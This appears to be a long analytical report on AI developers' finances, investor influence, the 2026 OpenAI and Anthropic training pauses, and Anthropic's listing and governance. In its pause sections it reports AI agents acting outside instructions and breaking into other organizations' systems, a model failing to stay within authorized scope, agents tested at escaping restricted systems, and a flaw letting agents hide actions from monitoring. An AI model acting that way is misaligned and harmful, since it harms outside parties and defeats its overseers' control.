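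Compute contracts also make it easier to go bankrupt, since a company with large fixed bills can't cut its spending when sales fall. Dario Amodei said on a podcast in early 2026 that if you misjudge growth by a single year, "then you go bankrupt".

Anthropic had $131.8bn in cash and short-term investments on 30 September, according to The Tech Portal. That would cover its bills for about 18 months, since they come to $69.8bn in the first year and average about $116bn a year between October 2027 and the end of 2030. The listing and the share sale alongside it raised more than $100bn, which extends this to nearly two and a half years.

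These figures leave out both Anthropic's other costs and its revenue, and customers would presumably keep paying for existing models during a pause. If the pause stopped Anthropic's growth completely, revenue would stay at $67.8bn a year and costs other than computing would stay at their third-quarter rate of about $31bn a year. Anthropic would then be short by about $33bn in the first year and $79bn in the second. It could have covered both shortfalls with the cash it held before the listing.

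So Anthropic can afford a pause of a few months. A long pause would threaten its ability to pay the other $825.6bn, which depends on growth. In the third quarter, computing cost it 58% of revenue. To keep that share steady while paying $116bn a year for computing, it would need annual revenue of about $200bn, three times its recent pace. Customers could also leave quickly during a long pause, because 79% of its revenue comes from usage-based sales rather than fixed subscriptions.

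If Anthropic paused training, it could, like Meta, use the idle chips to serve customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least 66% of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use, and at most 27% to serving customers. Anthropic says its customers want more compute than it can supply, so it would have buyers for the idle chips, at least at first.

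Anthropic's accounts therefore contradict the claim by Rosenbacke and colleagues that companies can't slow down, at least when the pause lasts only a few months. The claim is probably right for a pause of several years, unless the suppliers agree to be paid later.

### Funding that gets worse if growth slows

Some of Anthropic's suppliers lend it the money to pay them. Anthropic can cover some of its lease payments by issuing up to $42bn of convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares, to Broadcom, which makes Google's specialized AI chips. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the interest rate rises from 9% to 13% and Broadcom may exchange the notes for shares at 85% of the market price. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026) takes these terms from a report by Fortune.

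If Anthropic had issued all $42bn, missing the conditions would cost it almost $1.7bn a year in extra interest. Google has likewise tied $20bn of future investment to performance targets. None of these terms mentions safety, and a developer that lost customers because of a bad product would suffer in the same way as one that paused. They are still better evidence of financial pressure than anything in Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise, because they are contractual and attach financial consequences to slower growth.

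Competition and founders' ambition are enough to explain why Anthropic bought so much compute, so the purchases don't show that investors pushed for them. Amodei and his colleagues wanted the compute because they believe that access to computing power is the main limit on AI development. Mark Zuckerberg and Musk, whose shareholders can't outvote them, have also spent enormous sums on data centres. Once a company has signed such contracts, it has less freedom to change its plans.

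Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes a more relaxed view, arguing that Anthropic has the money for a short pause. It had raised $141bn and still had about $131bn of it, and its operations brought in more cash than they used in the first half of the year. But he reads the prospectus as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone.

### When the same investor owns several rivals

Many large investors hold shares in several competing companies, an arrangement that economists call common ownership. In the standard theory, managers serve the owners who have influence over them. If those owners also hold shares in a rival, managers give some weight to the rival's profits. Company A then maximizes

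A's profit + w × B's profit,

where the weight w is 0 if A's owners have no interest in B, and 1 if they own A and B in equal proportions.

The value of w is one sum divided by another. The first sum adds up each owner's influence over A multiplied by its share of B, and the second adds up each owner's influence over A multiplied by its share of A. If A has two equal owners, and one of them also owns half of B, the first sum is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the second is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so w is 0.5.

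Now suppose that A is an AI developer considering a pause. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the pause would cost A $30bn. A rival developer, B, would gain $20bn from customers who switch, and the rest of the stock market would save $15bn because an expensive accident becomes less likely.

An investor who owns only A loses $30bn from the pause and opposes it. An investor who owns both developers loses $10bn, because $20bn of A's loss goes to B. An investor who owns the whole market gains $5bn and should want the pause. With w at 0.5, A's managers would count half of B's gain and treat the pause as costing their owners $20bn, before counting the rest of the market.

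Owners need to be very diversified before this changes a decision. If A's managers applied a single weight to every other company's profits, the pause would be worthwhile only if that weight exceeded 86%. An investor who owns shares in every company also owns the chipmakers, and if the pause cut their profits by $10bn, the $5bn gain would become a $5bn loss. This is a serious problem for the argument in 2026, when AI shares have accounted for nearly three-quarters of the rise in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

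### The airline studies

Most of the debate over whether common ownership changes companies' behavior has been about air fares. *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2018) compared ticket prices on American routes as the overlap between airlines' shareholders changed. Some of those changes came from BlackRock's 2009 purchase of another large fund manager, which had little to do with airlines. The paper estimated that common ownership had raised fares by roughly 3% to 7%.

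Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) disputed the earlier finding in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry*. The earlier measure combines shareholders' overlap with airlines' market shares, which can move with prices for many reasons unrelated to common ownership. When they separated the two, they found that the market shares produced the correlation with prices. Critics also ask how a fund manager with a few per cent of an airline would get it to raise the fare on a particular route. Defenders reply that no order is needed, because airline managers may compete less hard when their owners don't reward them for taking a rival's customers.

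If, as one side argues, investors who own shares in rival companies soften competition between them, they might also weaken the race to release AI models, but the same mechanism would raise prices for customers. If the other side is right that these investors can't even get airlines to raise fares, which would make the investors money directly, they seem unlikely to get AI developers to pause.

### What large funds have asked for

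As far as the public record shows, no index fund, pension fund or sovereign wealth fund has pressed Anthropic, OpenAI and their rivals to cooperate on safety, though funds may have raised the subject in private. Some have invested enough to try. GIC, a Singaporean sovereign fund, has put more than $4.5bn into Anthropic, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Amazon and Alphabet are the only large shareholders Anthropic has disclosed, and it doesn't name most investors with less than 5%, so outsiders can't easily work out how many of its investors also hold shares in its rivals.

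The pension fund leaders who criticized SpaceX's governance before its listing were concerned with protections for long-term investors, not with safety cooperation, according to IBTimes UK's *Why is Anthropic Paying Elon Musk's SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month?* (2026).

Large funds have several reasons for keeping quiet. They can't outvote the founders at Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta or SpaceX. An index fund can't threaten to sell, because it must hold whatever is in the index. A fund that asked several developers to slow down together might also face antitrust problems, the issue in the airline argument. And funds that have made large gains on AI shares may not want a slowdown.

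Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest an easier step, which is for everyone who funds frontier AI to say publicly who inside a company can stop a system, who outside it checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than people can check it. A fund could ask each company in its portfolio these questions separately, without proposing any limit on output.

### What non-voting shares prevent

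Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of Anthropic, but only through Class N shares, which have no votes except where the law requires them. Buying more Class N shares therefore wouldn't give either company more votes. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), these shares generally become ordinary voting shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.

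Each partner's ownership is also limited. Amazon could reach 23.8% of Anthropic by converting all its notes, but it has chosen not to waive a 12% cap. The cap applies to the conversion of its notes, according to Clubic's *Google et Amazon vont détenir près d'un tiers d'Anthropic*, so Amazon's total stake can exceed 12%. Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Google's cap is 14.99%.

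In the theory of common ownership, an owner without influence drops out of the calculation of w, so Google's 13.7% stake in Anthropic gives Anthropic's managers no reason to protect Google's profits. The stake does give Google's managers a reason to care about Anthropic's profits, because Google owns a share of them whether or not it can vote. If Google paused a model and lost $10bn of profit to Anthropic, about $1.4bn of that would still belong to Google's shareholders. This makes a pause slightly cheaper for Google, though hardly by enough to change its decision.

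Voting limits don't reduce a supplier's power. Anthropic warns that its business could suffer if outside companies cut off its computing power or raised the price, and that its partners' incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own. Its contracts give it some protection. Microsoft, for example, can't simply walk away from its agreement. But the cloud companies can refuse to sell Anthropic more capacity, or promote their own models to customers over Claude. Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI in 2023 either, and it still helped to reverse the board's decision.

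### Why suppliers may not want a pause

Companies that sell compute earn more when developers train more and larger models. Suppose an investor owns 10% of a developer and also sells it chips. Suppose also that a joint pause would add $1bn to the developer's value, because the lower risk of an accident is worth slightly more than the lost sales. The investor's stake would gain $0.1bn. If the pause would also cost the investor $2bn in chip profits, the investor should oppose it, even though a shareholder that doesn't sell chips would support it.

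Broadcom has guaranteed part of the debt funding a $63bn purchase of equipment for Anthropic to lease. If Anthropic stopped paying and the equipment sold for too little to cover the debt, Broadcom could owe up to about $43bn. Broadcom therefore has a strong reason to want Anthropic's revenue to keep growing, but also a reason to fear an accident that would bankrupt Anthropic. A supplier that depends on one customer for many years may worry about such an accident more than a venture investor who plans to sell soon.

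A supplier with many customers has less reason to mind if one developer pauses alone, because that developer's customers move to rivals, who then need more chips. If every developer stops training at once, nobody buys the chips meant for training. The owners of a single developer, by contrast, prefer a joint pause, which costs them much less than pausing alone. Public investors could make developers less dependent on suppliers. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that money from the listing might give it more freedom to choose its equipment and sources of funding.

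## The training pauses and calls for a slowdown in 2026

Between July and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their training, OpenAI while it was seeking new funding and Anthropic while it was preparing to list its shares. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the money already committed to AI will prevent developers from slowing down. These halts show that investors don't make every pause impossible, but the halts were too short and limited to show how investors would react to a long one.

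### What stopped, and for how long

Developers train a frontier model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns from enormous amounts of text and other data. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks and gets feedback on the results. Most of the pauses followed incidents in which the companies' AI agents acted outside their instructions, sometimes by breaking into other organizations' computer systems.

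| Developer | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | RL training on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks in the summer |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI | Release of its Astra model | 7 August to early September |
| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity evaluations and its riskier RL environments | Several weeks in the summer |
| OpenAI | RL training and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, until 1 October |
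| OpenAI | Planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until it gets better at flagging misuse |

Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* dates the first stoppage to 20 July, when OpenAI shut down a service it used for training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the company's two-week pause on 18 August, when the pause had already ended but the largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company restarted that run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experiments. If the hold on the largest run began on 20 July, it lasted less than six weeks.

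Sales and smaller training runs continued throughout the pause. OpenAI's newsletter *Pacing our model development* stresses that the company hadn't paused all its research, training or products, but it also describes "great cost and delays to frontier research". Some of the cost will continue after the pause because OpenAI now monitors its models more closely. The company estimates that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

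OpenAI began its second halt around 20 September and announced it on 25 September. It said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again, according to the Los Angeles Times article *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). On 28 September, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

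During the September halt, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research systems, then fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company disclosed this on 23 October.

Anthropic was slower to accept that it had a problem. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that Anthropic had just insisted it didn't need to slow down because its safety measures were solid enough. In a post on 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks.

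Anthropic's later delay is different because no incident caused it, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He announced on 30 November that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the delay let Anthropic move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 issues in its internal systems. Anthropic kept selling its existing products, and had released two models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November.

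Outsiders can't easily check how long this delay was. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to resume. The newsletter still accepts that Anthropic probably postponed something, because its prospectus disclosed a delay and a false statement there carries legal risk.

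### Who decided, and why

No regulator appears to have ordered any of these halts. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay Astra (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). President Trump said in September that the US would not be "putting on brakes". Lawmakers were pressing developers to slow down, which may have had some effect, but the White House opposed a slowdown.

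OpenAI has also given some employees the power to stop work. If its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. Unless they establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. This power covers stopping one run for a short time. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI's directors took any part in the longer halts.

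OpenAI paused in the summer despite having a good competitive reason not to, since its main rival was saying it saw no need to pause. This made the pause unilateral, though it was small. The incidents explain it best, because a company that has just found its agents breaking into other people's systems has an obvious reason to stop and fix the problem, whatever its investors or competitors think.

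Employees later added pressure. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic in September and accused developers of "gambling with our lives". Staff at AI companies also signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Their actions contrast with those of the staff who forced OpenAI's board to reinstate Altman in 2023, and show that people paid partly in shares don't always push for speed. However, employees lose much less by signing a letter than they would from a long pause.

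Investors may even have favoured the halts, because OpenAI and Anthropic were both expected to go public and another serious incident could have ruined the offerings. But there is no public record of an investor asking for a halt or objecting to one.

### What happened to the money

OpenAI announced its second training halt on 25 September and resumed training on 1 October. On 29 September, Bloomberg reported that the company was seeking at least $30bn at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Investors in the funding talks therefore knew that OpenAI had stopped training its best models, and the talks continued.

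The Paypers (2026) later reported OpenAI's target valuation as $1,250bn before the new investment. Adding the $30bn investment brings it to $1,280bn, about 9% below the September figure. The pause is a poor explanation for the drop, because training had resumed by then and other technology valuations were falling too. The Nasdaq 100, an index that includes many large technology firms, fell 6.4% on 5 November alone.

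OpenAI's revenue kept growing. Two sources told Reuters in October that the company was hurrying to secure commitments before Anthropic's listing, and one said OpenAI had told investors that growth had accelerated since Astra's launch. That source put annualized revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) at $50bn and said OpenAI expected $70bn by the end of the year. In late September, Axios had already reported nearly $70bn, so the exact number is uncertain. Either way, OpenAI had a popular new model to sell while it fixed the systems it used to train the next one.

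The evidence from Anthropic's shares is harder to interpret. Prospective buyers valued the company at up to $2,000bn in early October. They lowered this to between $1,400bn and $1,500bn after a briefing on its finances later that month, and then to between $1,200bn and $1,300bn after the Nasdaq's fall. Anthropic had disclosed its training delay in its 26 October prospectus, so the delay could have contributed to the cuts. But The Paypers attributes them to the briefing and the market, and doesn't mention the delay.

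On 30 November, when Amodei announced the delay more prominently, Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading. An investor who had read the prospectus already knew that a delay was coming. According to Tech Trenches, the index company MSCI also added Anthropic to its global indexes that day, which forced index funds to buy the shares. Rumours of a breakthrough in defeating encryption were circulating too. The rise therefore makes it unlikely that many investors were alarmed by the delay, but it doesn't show that they liked it.

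### Why a long pause would be different

The halts cost these companies little relative to their valuations. Suppose OpenAI's next model would raise its annualized revenue by $20bn, the same increase it expected by the end of 2026, and that an 11-day halt delays the model by 11 days. OpenAI would lose about $0.6bn in sales, or 0.05% of a $1,250bn valuation, which most investors wouldn't notice.

A year's delay would cost $20bn on the same assumptions, but they would no longer be believable. Rivals would release better models, and customers who had been happy to wait 11 days would leave. Investors would also have to reconsider a valuation based on years of rapid growth. The cost of a pause therefore probably rises much faster than its length.

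Investors also had little chance to object beforehand. OpenAI's first two-week pause was over before the public heard about it, and investors learned of Anthropic's delay after the company had decided on it. They could have punished the companies afterwards, but by then the damage was clearly small.

Most of the halts also had an explanation that a purely selfish investor could accept, since a developer whose agents attack strangers may face lawsuits and lose customers. Anthropic's pretraining delay is better evidence that investors tolerate caution, because no incident forced it and they still bought the shares after the prospectus disclosed it. But Anthropic planned to wait only weeks, and it had newly released models to sell.

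In his November essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the technology could do so much good. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. If developers never attempt a long pause, the belief that pausing is infeasible and undesirable may explain this as well as investor pressure does.

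### Amodei's three steps

In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers slow how quickly they make models more capable, so that safety work can keep up. He had thought earlier calls for a pause made little sense because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. By 2026, he thought researchers could learn a great deal from existing models. He also thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong; the training pauses so far have totaled weeks.

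His plan had three steps:

1. Each developer gives independent evaluators permanent access to the company, much like an employee's. These embedded evaluators check whether it follows its own safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of AI progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
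3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, and find ways to check that everyone is keeping to it.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Altman agreed that developers needed to "pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow. He suggested companies could keep new capabilities from the public instead.

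According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, both Trump and the Chinese government rejected the proposal, and China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

On 29 September, Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. A committee would change little at OpenAI, which already had one. At Meta and SpaceX, the founders would have enough votes to decide who could sit on it.

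### What the companies have done since

Anthropic has made the most visible progress on the first step. It agreed in October to let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, assess its models and safety practices, and Amodei wrote in November that embedded evaluators had begun work. That month METR published a finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help as they would have without it. A government or a rival would want this kind of information before agreeing to limit the pace of AI development, and a company might prefer to keep it private.

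The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research carried out a pilot review at OpenAI earlier in 2026. In October, they reported finding several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A pilot review is also much less than the permanent access that Altman promised.

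The second step has led to joint safety work and an antitrust lawsuit, but no published agreement on the pace of development. On the third, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information about AI dangers, and Amodei welcomed a new hotline between the two countries for reporting incidents, but neither the agreement nor the hotline limits what anyone can build.

In November Amodei asked Congress to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer can use a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, with an exception for safety research.

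Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks a 14-day wait is hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off. Waiting 14 days for each would add 12 weeks in total, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment and says Anthropic may lengthen it.

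### Why evaluators came first

A developer can easily offer embedded evaluators on its own. They may leak a secret or publish something embarrassing, but they don't delay a model or send customers to a rival, whereas slower development does both. Amodei makes this point when he writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

Anthropic will wait 14 days on its own, but wants a law that makes everyone wait at least four times as long. The difference gives a rough idea of how much competition matters to the Anthropic co-founder. He also wants the US to keep its lead over China while American companies slow down. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his support for restricting chip exports and preventing the theft of American models.

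Investors lose money when their company slows down alone, so their interests and competition both discourage it from doing so. Musk's position helps separate the two influences, because other shareholders can't stop him from slowing xAI. He still doubted that research would slow, which rivalry explains better than fear of investors.

OpenAI's position is a little less conditional. In September, it promised to slow or stop work on any system it found it couldn't adequately safeguard, and did not mention what competitors were doing. But OpenAI decides when a risk is unacceptable, and Altman gave no date or number when he supported a slower pace across the industry.

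Embedded evaluators could make a pause among AI companies more likely. A company needs much less trust in its rivals to join a pause if inspectors can catch cheating early, and the evaluators could do that inspecting, provided each company lets them tell the others what they find.

### Whether the calls serve the companies making them

Many people suspect the leading developers want rules that protect them from competition. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, argues that companies with large legal teams would write the rules and then shut everyone else out, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

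Amodei replies that laws can exempt small companies. Lawfare notes that he cites laws in California and New York whose provisions apply to developers with at least $500m in annual revenue, but that startups dispute whether such exemptions spare them the cost of compliance. In *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, saanyaojha defends Amodei on different grounds, arguing that he made the same case for regulation when Anthropic was well behind OpenAI.

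The suspicion of self-interest is more reasonable for a joint slowdown than for a pause by one company. A leader that pauses alone gives its rivals time to catch up, but it keeps its lead if everyone slows down together. That may be why Meta's chief executive, whose company's models were behind at the time, did not want to take part. A joint slowdown could still be good for the public, even though its supporters include the companies with the most to gain from it.

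Others think the warnings were meant to sell shares. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that when their leaders called for a slower pace, Anthropic was preparing its listing and xAI had raised $20bn. Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic presented the same training delay as a risk before the listing and as leadership afterwards.

The companies gave these warnings when they needed money, which is awkward, but models were also improving quickly in those months, so the timing fits a sincere warning as well. Telling investors that the industry might lose control of its products also seems more likely to deter them than attract them. If the critics are right that the warnings did attract investment, investors must not mind caution much, at least while it costs them little.

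thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a cost to itself. His objection is to what Amodei calls the "race to the top", the idea that a successful company can lead its rivals to copy its safety practices. Altman's quick promise to admit evaluators is a good example of this working. But thezvi argues that Anthropic's success also encourages rivals to build powerful AI faster, and that even its own safety standards are far too low.

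### Who could stop a developer

The accord's obvious weakness is that nobody can sue a company for ignoring it. Its defenders can argue that employees, customers and journalists can hold a company to a public promise. Anthropic, as a listed company, could also face lawsuits if it misled shareholders about keeping its promises. These threats are fairly weak, and they would be weakest when a rival was about to take the lead.

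Rosenbacke and colleagues complain, more basically, that the industry is organized so that "nobody is positioned to say no". The halts of 2026 show that this isn't literally true inside OpenAI and Anthropic, where somebody said no several times. They accept that each company can slow its own work. Their claim is much stronger when applied to outsiders, since embedded evaluators can observe, warn and publish, but can't stop a training run.

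Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that, unlike the evaluators, bank supervisors can't lose their funding because the bank dislikes their conclusions, can escalate from questions to orders, and can ultimately freeze a product or block a dividend. The paper proposes that developers pay into a common fund for supervisors who could halt any action on a short, published list, such as starting a very large training run. Three of its authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have a stake in the general idea.

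If only one developer gave outsiders this power, it could lose months to its rivals. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore suggest that, as with some treaties, the power should take effect only once a set number of developers have signed up. Investors should find this easier to accept than a promise to pause alone. But the researchers concede that a company told to stop a project worth years of work could withdraw from the contract or move the work abroad, and that only a law would bind unwilling companies.

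## Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, after the largest initial public offering on record. Public shareholders can't outvote the company's founders or its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the directors. But they can push the share price down, and the listing gives them more information and new grounds to sue.

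### Five classes of shares

Anthropic has separated the right to its profits from the right to choose its directors. The table is based on the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October. The partners' stakes and the number of board seats come from *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article about the final version of the prospectus.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
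|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other ordinary shareholders | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon (14.6% of all stock) and Google (13.4%) | None, except where the law requires them | Yes, the same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other three directors | No |
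| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The founders' Class F share keeps its 50.1% however many ordinary shares Anthropic issues. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, so any four of the seven can usually decide, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F votes generally follow those of the Class A holders, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, so outside investors could then settle the dispute.

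The seven founders hold about 1.7bn Class A shares, based on figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. That is roughly 9% of the company, including some stock options and some shares that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, votes for others. If a pause cost shareholders $25bn, as in the hypothetical example, the founders would lose a little over $2bn between them. They have also pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, so much of the loss would fall on the charities. Anthropic's founders could therefore bear the financial losses from being either careful or reckless, much like the founders of Alphabet and Meta.

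If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a further 450-day period begins, after which the founders lose control and Anthropic takes back the Class F share for nothing. Class A holders would then elect three directors and the Trust would still elect four. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would also split into three groups serving three-year terms, which would make it harder for a hostile bidder to replace directors quickly.

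### Who would win a dispute

If Anthropic's board ordered a costly pause and outside investors objected, the investors could not vote on the pause or remove any of the directors who ordered it. They could sue, but a public benefit corporation's directors would very likely win. The investors' remaining option would be to sell their shares, but Anthropic would not need a high share price until it next wanted to raise money or pay staff in shares.

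The outcome would be harder to predict if the Trust wanted a pause and Amodei didn't. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that the Trust doesn't set strategy and can't dismiss the chief executive directly. It would have to persuade its four directors to act, or replace them with people who would. This could take weeks, and a dangerous training run might finish in the meantime.

The Trust also needs its seats to be full. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reported in October that one of the Trust's four seats was vacant, which left it with three of the six serving directors. The charter at that time let the chief executive break a tie, so if the Trust's three directors had wanted a pause and the other three hadn't, Amodei could have decided. Zinner notes that one of the Trust's seats requires additional approval, which might make it slower to fill.

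A second dispute might arise if the founders or investors wanted to remove a director elected by the Trust. They would generally have to persuade the Trust, because the founders' 50.1% doesn't apply to those seats. The trustees serve renewable one-year terms and choose their own successors by majority vote. They must give advance notice of appointments to the board's nominating and governance committee, which includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister. She can serve on it because the Trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a controlled company, which exempts it from Nasdaq's requirement that the committee be independent.

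The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, but the directors they elect may have one. loops lists Chris Liddell, a former White House official, among the Trust's directors. He bought shares at the offer price on 20 November, so he now loses money when the share price falls, though that doesn't make him a bad judge of safety.

The third dispute, over abolishing the Trust, matters most because the power to abolish it can be used as a threat. Fried and Reiter described a termination clause that let a large majority of shareholders remove the mission guardians. The details before the listing were hard to establish. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an automated summary of an older charter, gives thresholds of 85% for shareholders generally and 75% for the founders' voting stock after November 2024. By October 2026, loops could find no clause in the charter that let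 shareholders override the Trust. Converting the Trust's Class T share into ordinary stock required the Trust's consent and large majorities of several share classes. He presumed that the power to dissolve the Trust was in its trust agreement, which is not public.

The listing seems to have given this power to insiders. Mowshowitz concludes from the October prospectus that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. This would explain why Anthropic created Class E, which gives employees votes on a few matters and no share of the profits. It also suggests that outside investors can neither start nor block such a move, though that depends on the exact majorities required. Libnanews confirms that the final prospectus has separate conditions for changing the Class T arrangement, but doesn't describe them.

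On this reading, Fried and Reiter's remedy for reckless guardians no longer works as they intended, because investors would need the founders and staff to agree with them. The founders and staff might well agree if the guardians' decision had cut the value of everyone's shares, since the staff own Class A stock too.

OpenAI's employees had no vote in 2023 and defeated their board by threatening to resign. Anthropic has given its employees a formal role, which should make a similar dispute less chaotic. Because of that role, the Trust also has to consider how employees with most of their savings in Anthropic shares would view an expensive pause. But many of these employees joined because of Anthropic's caution, and they may side with the Trust against managers who want to move faster.

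### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic told prospective shareholders that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests" and reduce the value of their shares. It said it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public benefit purpose. It also said Class A holders couldn't change the outcome of a shareholder vote "regardless of how they vote".

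These statements are useful evidence about investors, because Anthropic published them before the sale and people still bought the shares. They also help protect Anthropic legally, since a shareholder who loses money because of a pause will struggle to claim that the company didn't disclose the risk. Companies warn about almost every risk in a prospectus for this reason, so investors can't infer from the warnings how likely Anthropic is to pause.

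Anthropic was more specific about what it would do without its competitors. Mowshowitz reports that it committed to embedded evaluators on its own, but said that any slowdown in AI development would have to be industry-wide. An investor could reasonably conclude that Anthropic would accept some inspection and a few short delays, but would not give up its competitive position.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also told investors that its core plan was to "close the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do so. Amodei has asked Congress for a waiting period that would slow this process. The two positions are consistent if the law also delays Anthropic's rivals. But shareholders have a strong reason to oppose any waiting period that applies to Anthropic alone, including a longer version of its voluntary 14-day wait.

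The prospectus also warns investors about dangers to humanity, which few companies do. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* quotes warnings that AI could "destabilize the geopolitical order" and develop beyond people's ability to understand and control it. A Greek news report from newmoney, *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, cites a warning about catastrophic or existential risks to humanity.

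Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic still understated the danger. He complains that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most problems in controlling AI as ordinary engineering. In his view, Anthropic also played down how much it was willing to pay for safety, because it wanted to sound like a normal company. If he is right, investors influenced how Anthropic described the danger without making threats or setting conditions, because Anthropic needed to sell them shares. But a prospectus has to describe hundreds of risks, and Amodei's essays, which anyone could read before buying, are much blunter.

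newmoney also reports a less familiar warning, that competition, rapid growth or the loss of senior staff could make Anthropic drift from its mission. Anthropic presents this as a business risk, since the drift might damage the culture that attracts its employees. The Harvard note on "amoral drift" treats investors and employees as causes of the problem. Here Anthropic was telling investors that they would be among its victims.

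### The offering and the first weeks of trading

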